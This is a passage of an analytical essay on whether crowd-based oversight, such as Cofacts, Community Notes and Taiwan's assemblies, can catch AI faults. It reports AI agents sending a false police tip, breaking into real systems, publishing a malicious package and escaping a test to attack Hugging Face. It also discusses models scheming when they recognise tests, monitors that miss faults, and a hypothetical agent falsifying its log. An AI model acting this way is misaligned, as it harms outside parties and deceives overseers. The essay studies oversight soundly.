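|---|---|
| 18 July 2026 | Claude submits the false tip. The site marks it as spam and never forwards it to detectives. |
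| July | Anthropic begins its review. |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, who then find the tip in the site's records. |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other unintended actions. |

The police therefore learned of the tip 81 days after it arrived. Fortune does not say when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of that time was spent finding it and how much reporting it.

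The tip did little damage only because the site's filter caught it. The same report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders could identify the Philadelphia site because the police spoke publicly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

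A company can miss such events even when it has every record. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Preparing files for METR, the outside evaluator, led staff to notice the omission in August, before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

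### Why a crowd could see one case but not the other

ChatGPT's flattery appeared in a great many conversations at once, and users could recognise it without special knowledge. A screenshot was enough to show it, and anyone who doubted the screenshot could check by typing a bad idea into ChatGPT. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily because it still had the previous version.

Claude submitted the Philadelphia tip during an internal task, with no outside user involved. The police received the tip but saw it as more spam, and nothing they have described indicated that an AI model had written it. Anthropic could connect the form to the model but had either not yet looked or not yet disclosed the connection. More volunteers would not have helped, because none of them had access to the police's or Anthropic's records. News-based archives could not list the case until October.

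Outsiders can sometimes detect an agent's actions when those actions affect them. In July 2026, Faisal reports, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. A technology company is much more likely to investigate a break-in than a police tip line is to investigate spam. If agents had to identify themselves when they submitted a form, the police might have been able to ask Anthropic about the tip in July.

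On the facts known so far, neither the flattery nor the tip would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. For most everyday misbehaviour, the law relies on developers to act voluntarily and on public attention, and of these two cases only the flattery was the kind of fault that gets public attention.

### What Cofacts has that AI reporting lacks

Cofacts collects, checks and replies to messages in one place. Someone who gets a strange answer from a chatbot has no comparable public service to send it to. They can't easily find out whether others have had the same answer, what caused it, or whether the developer has fixed it. The AI Incident Database is shared and searchable, but its entries record events and seldom tell a user what to do. The developer's staff may know these things, but they mostly keep complaint records private.

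A shared database of answered reports would be harder to build for AI than for rumours. People forward a rumour in much the same words, so Cofacts can match it by its text, but a model's fault may look different in every conversation. The database would therefore have to group reports by behaviour, which takes more judgement. It would also have to record the model's version, because answers go out of date. For example, a warning that ChatGPT had become too flattering was correct on 26 April 2025 but needed revising three days later.

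The freedom to add a competing answer would also be less useful. A Cofacts volunteer who doubts an explanation can look for better sources, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation of the flattery by inspecting the training signals the company blames.

Privacy is another obstacle. The author of a forwarded rumour is usually a stranger who wanted it to spread, but a chatbot conversation may contain the user's medical history or an employer's secrets. The link that MonitrLLM relies on can expose all of it. The AI Incident Database has an entry on more than 100,000 conversations that reportedly became public after search engines indexed such links. Ojewale and colleagues told their students not to submit anything sensitive, which protected the students but excluded many of the conversations in which bad advice could do the most harm.

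## Public judgement of AI behaviour through assemblies and bridging

A shared database of AI faults would need some agreement on which answers and actions count as faults. Tang wants the public to decide this, partly through citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen to mirror the population deliberates and recommends rules. Tang's main example is an assembly that Taiwan held in March 2024.

### What the 2024 assembly discussed

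In AI Frontiers, Tang recalls opening Facebook and seeing an AI-generated scam ad in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared to offer investment advice in Mandarin. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and 447 people deliberated in groups of ten. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament. Tang writes that the scam ads were gone by 2025.

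The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official record, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, describes a broader subject than advertising. The assembly met online on 23 March to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people read. One of its four questions was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely, and none was specifically about advertising. The question in the text message, as Tang quoted it in a talk archived on SayIt, was also about a "new challenge to information integrity". Planning had started by 6 February, when seven experts met to advise on the reading material.

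The text messages brought in 1,760 valid replies. A team at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, working with Stanford University, chose participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, watched two short videos and split into 44 groups. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). Everyone filled in the same questionnaire before and after.

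In *A Good Enough Ancestor*, testimony to the Canadian Senate, Tang (2026) said that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. But in the official account, the organisers wrote the proposals beforehand, and the groups submitted questions for the experts.

The participants were also less typical of Taiwan than Tang suggests. Of the 436 people who completed both questionnaires, 88% had a college degree or higher, although Tang writes that the participants mirrored the population by education, among other things. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 54%. Fewer than 1% of people who got a text message sent a valid reply, so the participants probably cared more about the subject than most people do.

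| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspending AI systems that break the standards until someone corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| A representative civic group oversees fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

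Most participants already supported fines when they arrived, so an ordinary survey would have found that support too. The discussion mainly made people more cautious, especially about forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms. This change is the best evidence that deliberation added something, because an ordinary survey would have missed it. The average number of factual questions participants answered correctly also rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.0. The ministry reports no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so some of these changes may come from answering the same questions twice.

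### The law that followed

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July. It covers advertising on services run by Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, sets out the main duties:

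- Platforms must verify who places and who pays for each advertisement, and disclose this to viewers.
- Advertisements that show a person's likeness made with AI must carry a label.
- Platforms must remove or block a suspected scam advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice, suspend the advertiser's account and give the police the advertiser's details.
- Every year they must publish how many advertisements they removed and how many accounts they suspended.

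A platform that fails to act on a notice can share liability for the victims' losses. The ministry can also fine it and, in serious cases, slow down or block its traffic. Taipei Times (2024) put the maximum fine for missing the 24-hour deadline at NT$25 million, or about US$780,000. The identity checks took effect on 1 January 2025.

### Whether the scam advertisements disappeared

The Taipei Times reported that Taipei's city government alone notified Meta of 1,763 infractions on Facebook between 18 June and 14 July 2025. The ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million for failing to remove 77 of the advertisements in time.

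In September 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. More than 3.1 million of these removals came in 2026, according to *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026). If both figures count the same thing, Meta removed about 350,000 a month up to the end of 2025 and nearly 480,000 a month after that. The increase may come from better detection, and Meta may have caught many of the advertisements before anyone saw them, but the 2026 removals show that scam advertisements had not disappeared by 2025.

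Tang's narrower claim to the Canadian Senate, that impersonation and deepfake advertisements fell by more than 90% in 2025, is more plausible. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026) credits the ministry's automated detection tool with helping to cut scam advertisements from 77,000 a week to fewer than 900. However, it also reports that monthly losses from online scams fell by nearly US$700 million, when Taiwan's total fraud losses in August 2024 were only about US$430 million. Its other figures therefore need independent confirmation.

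The police figures on losses are better evidence, though they cover all fraud, including scams that begin with a phone call. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, citing the police's public dashboard, reports that losses in November 2025 were 57% lower than in August 2024. Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), a summary of a government announcement, reports a further fall in April 2026.

| Month | Reported fraud losses |
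|---|---|
| August 2024 | about NT$13.9 billion |
| April 2025 | about NT$7.7 billion |
| November 2025 | NT$5.99 billion |
| April 2026 | NT$4.93 billion |

The figures for August 2024 and April 2025 are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

Fake investment schemes, the kind the fake Jensen Huang promoted, seem to have declined faster. Victims lost NT$8.9 billion to them in August 2024, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, and about NT$2.5 billion in October 2025, according to the Taipei Times. That is a fall of 72%. But the October figures list investment scams that begin with a fake romance separately, at NT$1.1 billion. If the August figure included those, the fall was 59%, about the same as for fraud as a whole.

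The number of cases is harder to interpret because the definition of a recorded crime changed in September 2024, according to the New Taipei City Police Department. TVBS News reported a drop from 19,590 cases in August 2024 to 15,177 in July 2025. Fraud still made up more than a third of all recorded crime in the year to August 2025, according to the Taipei Times.

Together, the figures suggest that losses fell sharply and perhaps that people saw fewer scam advertisements. Opposition legislators nonetheless complained in September 2026 that fraud had cost NT$164.3 billion in two years and that 90% of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms. They also calculated that the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*.

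### What the assembly contributed

Tang told the Canadian Senate that the government adopted ideas that more than 85% of the assembly supported, including shared liability, identity checks and slower connections for platforms that broke the rules. The questionnaire results the ministry published include none of these three, but they do include fines and labels for AI-generated content, both of which became law. The ministry makes the more modest claim that the assembly's results match the cabinet's draft.

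Some of the law's main ideas were also older than the assembly. Chung and Chung, in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, describe an earlier police rule that gave platforms 24 hours to remove fraudulent investment advertisements, with a fine of NT$120,000 for each violation. Google had been checking financial advertisers in Taiwan since 2022, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The government also consulted the platforms several times while drafting the law.

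The assembly may still have made the law easier to pass. A government that feared accusations of censorship could show that informed citizens supported tough penalties, and legislators from rival parties could support the bill without seeming to follow the government. Interviews with those legislators or records of their debates could show whether this happened. Without them, the fact that the law followed the assembly is weak evidence of influence, because the cabinet might have proposed much the same law anyway.

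The assembly's effect on the advertisements was indirect at most. The identity checks made it harder for scammers to buy advertisements anonymously, and the deadline and fines gave platforms a reason to remove scam advertisements quickly. Automated tools also found more of them. TVBS News reported that police broke up more than 2,000 fraud rings and arrested nearly 16,000 suspects in seven months of 2025. This police work would have reduced losses even if the advertising rules had stayed the same. These changes came so close together that national totals don't show how much each one contributed.

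Ordinary people helped find the scams through a reporting website. By July 2026 it had received more than one million reports, and officials and platforms had taken down over 500,000 advertisements and messages, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. Taiwan's public therefore considered what the rules should be in the assembly, and separately reported possible violations through the website for officials to act on. When someone reports a misbehaving chatbot, there is usually no official who can order the developer to respond within a day.

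### Assemblies that wrote rules for language models

Taiwan had already asked the public about AI itself. In May 2023 its Ministry of Digital Affairs joined a project of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* lists three main concerns among participants in that year's workshops, including whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour AI saves and how to tell true information from false.

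Tang has said that the assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different "constitutions" for AI models, and takes this as a reason to adapt models to each community. The two cities may want different things, but two groups from the same city might also have written different rules. Running several assemblies in each city would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

The best-known experiment of this kind also trained a model on the public's rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic already trained its models partly by having them criticise and revise their own answers according to written principles. For the experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on such principles using Polis, the voting tool that maps groups of opinion, contributing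 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support across the opinion groups, and rewrote them in a form suitable for training.

They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, and the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So a developer can train a model on public input without making it noticeably less capable. The experiment provides less evidence that the finished model matched what the participants wanted, because the researchers made many choices between the votes and the training.

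Goldberg and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of how such tools can find common ground on a politicised subject. They also warn that public consultations are too often one-off experiments, largely because it takes so much staff time to prepare participants, interpret the results and persuade decision-makers to use them.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had drawn on this research to add a principle on respect for the rights of disabled people. Meta has also worked with Stanford on a public deliberation about AI chatbots in several countries, described in CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

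No major developer appears to be bound by the results of such an exercise. Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to keep and could drop them later. Taiwan's assembly had no power over Meta until parliament passed a law with fines attached. A developer could bind itself more loosely than a law would by promising, before an assembly meets, to adopt any rule that wins a certain level of support or publish its reasons for refusing. Outsiders could then at least count how often the company refused.

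### Training a model on approval from opposing groups

Assemblies meet occasionally, but a model answers questions all day, many of which no written rule anticipated. Reinforcement learning from community feedback is a proposed way to build the public's judgement into the model itself. Li and colleagues describe it for AI note writers, and Tang wants to use it for assistants that serve particular communities. It has four steps:

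1. People with different views rate a large number of the model's outputs.
2. A second model learns from these ratings to predict how various kinds of people would rate something new.
3. A program combines the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score, as in Community Notes.
4. Training adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, often relies on a small group of raters who pick the better of two answers, so the model can learn their tastes. If the reward is a bridging score instead, an answer that delights one side and annoys the other scores lower than one that both sides find reasonable.

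Li and colleagues present this as a research plan and report no test of it. *Supernotes* (2024), by De, Bakker and colleagues, tested a related idea. Their program wrote many candidate notes for each of 100 posts, then chose the one that a model trained on past ratings predicted would appeal to a wide range of people. Participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing note about 75% of the time, which suggests that predicted ratings are good enough to choose between notes. But training a model to score well on these predictions is riskier, because the model has many more chances to learn what the predictor wrongly rewards. The version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data is closer to real use, but X's program also filters the drafts heavily, so the notes' success rate is weak evidence about the effect of the training.

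Li and colleagues expect a simple version to produce bland text, because a cautious answer that offends nobody easily earns a high score. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a politician's claim about a tax cut was true, and the claim was false. An answer that clearly explains this might win approval from 90% of the politician's opponents but only 30% of supporters. An evasive answer saying that economists disagree might win 70% from each side. The simplified bridging formula worked through earlier averages the two approval rates and subtracts 0.2. The accurate answer scores 0.40 and the evasive one 0.50, so training would favour the evasive answer.

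To counter this, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach. This might make the writing livelier, but a novel answer can be just as evasive. A more direct remedy would be to check answers against evidence first and reward none that fail, however popular they are. Someone would then have to decide which evidence counts, so the developer would again need experts for part of the work.

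Bridging also would not reliably prevent flattery like ChatGPT's in April 2025, because people on both sides may enjoy hearing that their plans are brilliant, and their shared approval would count as helpfulness.

### The proposal for "Community notes for everything"

Another way to use bridging is to attach corrections to what people read instead of changing the model. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this "Community notes for everything". A browser would show a small card with evidence and links next to a questionable claim anywhere on the internet, but only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum would find the card helpful.

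Some AI systems would write the cards. Others would predict whether readers would approve of them, based on who usually reads the site, so a card could appear before anyone had rated it. Readers' actual reactions would then correct the predictions. This could solve the problem of notes appearing too late, but it gives up human approval before publication, which Li and colleagues consider the basis of trust in Community Notes.

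Forethought's proposal covers misleading content from any source, but it would be hard to apply to chatbots. Forethought estimates that checking a short post would cost between one and ten cents, which is cheap for a post with thousands of readers but might be too expensive for a chatbot answer, which usually has only one. Other people also can't rate the answer unless the reader shares the conversation. The cards would work better for questions that many people ask in similar words, such as whether a particular vaccine is safe during pregnancy.

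Forethought proposes public tests of AI systems themselves. One is to give a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in which company or ideology holds a certain position. If the model treats the position more favourably when its own developer holds it, comparing the answers will show this. Such a test can find a bias that every reader overlooked, because no individual reader sees both versions.

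### Is an answer on abortion fair, and did an agent falsify a log?

Whether approval from opposing groups is useful depends on what the raters can judge. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain the abortion debate, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights rate the answer for fairness. In a separate case, an agent deletes files it was told to keep, then writes in its log that it deleted nothing. The same people rate whether the log is reliable. The approval rates below are invented, and the scores follow the simplified formula, with X's threshold of 0.40.

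| Item | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Viewpoint factor | Helpfulness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair answer on abortion | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| Answer slanted towards +1 | 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Not accepted |
| Accurate log | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| Falsified log | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | Accepted |

The score separates the two abortion answers because the people whose view the slanted answer misrepresents are well placed to notice. Opponents and supporters of abortion each know whether a summary gives the arguments their own side makes, so each side checks for mistakes that the other might welcome. Their reactions are also part of what fairness means here, since it would be odd to call a summary fair if most people on one side could not recognise their own position in it.

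Even so, an answer that both sides approve could still have faults. It might give the wrong legal time limit for an abortion in a certain state, which someone would have to catch by looking up the law. An answer that ignores people with mixed views might also pass, because an algorithm with only one line of disagreement places them midway between the two camps. Forethought's paired scenarios could help show, for example, whether the chatbot writes a strong essay for one side but refuses to write one for the other.

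The bridging score can't distinguish the false log from the accurate one because raters on both political sides see the same convincing text. Their politics give them no reason to notice different things about it, so their agreement adds no evidence that the log is accurate. Adding ten thousand raters would only give a more precise measure of how convincing the log looks. Some raters might be suspicious of the false log, but they would probably be just as suspicious of an accurate one written in the same style.

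To find out what happened, someone needs a record that the agent could not alter. The storage system may have recorded each deletion, or a backup may contain files that are now missing. An engineer can compare these with the agent's log and rule out innocent explanations, such as another program deleting the files at the same time. One person with the right records can correctly contradict everybody else. If only the developer has the records, outsiders need access to them before a vote is worthwhile.

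The public can contribute more once the facts are clear, because people who vote before anyone has checked the records may judge an event that never took place. Suppose the agent deleted the files because it thought they contained a virus, then hid the deletion to avoid alarming the user. People may reasonably disagree about whether it should ever delete protected files in an emergency, or how much it must tell the user. An assembly could recommend a rule, and ratings from opposing groups could show whether a proposed explanation to users seems fair.

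### What would ratings of AI divide people over?

In the abortion example, the line of disagreement was chosen in advance. A real system would have to infer it from ratings, and people may disagree about AI in ways that have little to do with politics. Some users want a chatbot to refuse risky requests, while others find refusals patronising. People also differ in how much they trust AI companies and whether they prefer long, friendly answers or short, blunt ones.

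The algorithm finds whichever line best explains the ratings it receives. If most of those ratings concern everyday answers, that line might separate people who like detail from people who like brevity. A high score would then mean that both groups approved. It would be little help in judging whether an answer about abortion was fair, because supporters and opponents of abortion rights could be spread evenly along the line. Whoever chooses the answers that people rate therefore influences which disagreements the algorithm takes into account.

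One solution is to fit a separate model for each subject, as Polis draws a new map for each conversation. Each subject would need plenty of ratings, and someone would have to decide where one subject ends and another begins. Researchers could check whether a single line is enough by repeating Andreou and Sirivianos's test on ratings of AI. The second line they found in Community Notes, trust in institutions, might well appear there too, since raters would often have to judge whether a chatbot should repeat official advice.

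The choice of line also affects how much experts count. Suppose one rater in ten is an engineer who has checked the storage system's records and rejects the falsified log, while 80% of the other raters approve it. If the line divides raters by politics and the engineers are spread evenly along it, approval is 72% on each side, the score is 0.52, and the system accepts the log. If the line instead separates engineers from everyone else, approval is 0% on one side and 80% on the other. The score falls to 0.20, and the engineers block the log despite their small number.

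The algorithm would probably not find that second line unless many of the rated items were technical, because the ratings of a tenth of the raters on a few items explain little of the overall pattern. A filter on raters like the one in Community Notes might also remove the engineers, because their ratings would differ from the final result even when they were right. An oversight system that needs their knowledge would have to identify them in some other way, for instance by asking anyone who disputes a log to attach the records they checked.

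## Which features carry over to advanced AI and which do not

Cofacts and Community Notes succeeded partly because everyone in a chat can read a false message, anyone can look for evidence against it, and the same message keeps coming back. AI faults often lack these properties, and when these are missing, copying the networks' design would not reproduce their results. The table lists five features of the networks and the conditions that made them work.

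| Feature | Condition | How false claims meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Open reporting by anyone | People can see the problem | Everyone who receives a rumour can read it |
| Stored, reusable answers | The problem recurs | People sent Cofacts about twelve messages for every request that volunteers had to handle |
| Bridging | Outsiders can check it | Raters can open a note's links and compare them with the post |
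| Open records | Outsiders can check it | Anyone may watch a Taiwanese vote count and look up the station's result |
| Rapid response | A late correction still helps, and someone acts on it | People who meet the rumour later can read the correction and ignore the rumour |

### Open reporting needs faults that people can see

A LINE user who doubts a message has the whole message to hand. Someone using an AI system sees only their own session, and may not notice a fault or bother to report it. The number of reports depends on three things:

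**reports per day = runs per day × share of runs with the fault × share of faults that someone reports**

Suppose a fault occurs in one in 10,000 runs, and people notice and report it one time in 100. The invented figures below compare a popular product with a company's internal use of the same model.

| | Public product | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Faults per day | 100 | 1 |
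| Reports | One a day | One in 100 days |

For the public product, a pattern would probably be clear within a week or two. For internal use, there is a 37% chance that no report arrives in the first 100 days, even though the fault would occur about 100 times in that period. The company can compensate for the low volume only by noticing a much larger share of the faults. An automated monitor that caught half of them would alert the company every two days, but it would not alert the public.

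High volume also brings more false reports. If users of the public product wrongly reported one run in 10,000, the one genuine report each day would arrive with 100 mistaken ones. Someone would have to sort them, and that kind of work overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

Internal use matters more than its small volume suggests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards, and may let them change code or start training runs. Regulators depend on what the company tells them about internal use, because it doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a product on sale does.

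The law only partly fills the gap. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but as of January 2026, Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them and no duty to hand over the underlying test data. New York's RAISE Act adds a register of developers, so the state knows whom to ask, but the register does not list the systems they run. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all.

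Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company could reach had noticed the break-ins by Claude models, though the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. All these incidents left traces on other organisations' computers, but a model that quietly skewed its developer's own research would leave none outside the company.

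### Tests are a weaker substitute than they look

Testers don't have to wait for a fault to turn up by chance, but their results mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, measure this as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the difference is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary runs. Repeating the same tests would not reveal this, because they measure only the rate in tests.

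Models can recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random record of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer did best. The benchmark measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they act on it.

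The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes similar work in which the effect's size and direction varied between models.

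*SayDo* (2026), which tested models as robot controllers, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. Suspicion may not explain the difference, because a blatant danger could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the instruction anyway. Across all the models, *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

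Test results therefore remain useful, but they are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use than their precise percentages suggest. They can also be too weak to support a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

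### Stored answers could become stored tests

AI faults recur because millions of people may use identical copies of a model, so a weakness that one user encounters is present for all of them. But the same fault can take different forms, which makes it hard to match to a prewritten answer. For example, a model that is too eager to finish a task might send a false police tip in one run and break into a company's systems in another.

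Saving the situation that produced a fault and rerunning it on later models suits AI better than a written explanation does. After the break-ins, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A written explanation of the original incident could not have shown that the fault persisted in newer models or that it had become less common.

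In an interview for the AI Now Institute, Tang calls for "a very short feedback loop" from a harm that a local community notices to a benchmark that a country can enforce. A volunteer group could contribute the situation in which the harm arose, and testers could run it on every new model.

Unlike stored answers, stored tests become less useful over time. A developer can train on a published test until the model passes it without fixing the underlying weakness, and the model may learn to recognise the test. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to predict real-world behaviour. A public archive would need a steady supply of new cases, and testers would probably have to keep some of them private.

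### Bridging and open records need facts that outsiders can check

Bridging carries over to judging whether a chatbot's answer is fair, as in the abortion example, but not to establishing what an agent did on a company's servers. Raters can usually open a Community Note's sources, but they cannot see the evidence of what the agent did.

Publishing records would help, but a record of an AI system is harder to interpret than a vote count. For example, in July Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that conclusion for Claude Mythos 5, after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly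 changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic published the transcript of that incident, so outsiders can look for things its staff missed. But someone who had only the transcript could easily have repeated Anthropic's first mistake. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning made much the same mistake when Anthropic tried it on the incident. To check such a case properly, outsiders need to run the model themselves and see independent records.

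Unlike tally sheets, AI records can also help attackers. A full account of a break-in may show the next attacker where the weakness is, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for withholding details of its models' later unintended actions. The reason is legitimate, but the company could also use it to withhold embarrassing facts, and readers can't tell which kind of detail is missing. For internal use, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a middle course in which developers disclose how much autonomy a model has and how people supervise it. This would indicate how serious an accident could become.

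Even a limited disclosure can prompt a search elsewhere. Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic responded by starting a review of its own records, and it found the three break-ins within another day. Disclosure worked here because a rival had its own records and a reason to search them, so volunteers could not have filled this role.

### An hour can be too late

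A correction that arrives a day late still helps people who have not yet seen a rumour, and it can change the minds of those who have. Late correction is just as useful for some AI faults. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within a few days, and users who had received bad advice could still reconsider it.

An agent's actions may be harder to undo. During its break-in, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, far sooner than most notes appear on X. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run the package, and the model had used one company's passwords to enter more of that company's systems. A volunteer who spotted the package that evening could have warned the victims but not prevented the damage.

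Only software placed where the action happens can respond this quickly. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it occurs, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic ran those tests after it knew what to look for, so they give less assurance about unfamiliar faults. Human reports still matter afterwards, because they can lead to a change that protects everyone who later uses the model from the same fault.

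### Who can change or stop an AI system

Publishing a correction can be enough to counter a rumour because the harm comes through people's beliefs. A reader who accepts the correction can ignore the rumour, even if nobody deletes it. A warning about an AI system lets its users switch to another product, but the system goes on behaving the same way for everyone else, and it may also affect people who have never used it. To change that, someone with access to the system has to retrain, restrict or stop it.

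Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told OpenAI in 2023 that communities with open models could correct biases themselves. However, a community that fixes its own copy cannot recall the copies other people have.

For closed models, the developer holds most of the power and can use it quickly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also responded quickly to a case of human misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted the company to contractors using models without permission. Their route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. In both cases, the delay came before Anthropic knew about the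 problem. A developer might act more slowly if stopping meant withdrawing a profitable product.

Governments have less direct control. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the state's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while the government checks their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The EU has a stronger formal power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusal. But the Act's coverage of internal use is uncertain, so it is also uncertain how far this power would apply to a model that never leaves the company.

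The American federal government has relied mainly on pressure. In October 2026 its AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, citing a State Department spokesman). A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down its most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires reports only of certain grave events that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which the bill's sponsors used as an example, began in a test, so the Secretary might not hear of a similar incident that called for stopping a model.

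Outside auditors are the newest part of the system. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety". They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

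An auditor inside the company could see what the public can't, including internal use, so the pledge to hire auditors would address the visibility problem if they get enough access. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord behind them also has no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

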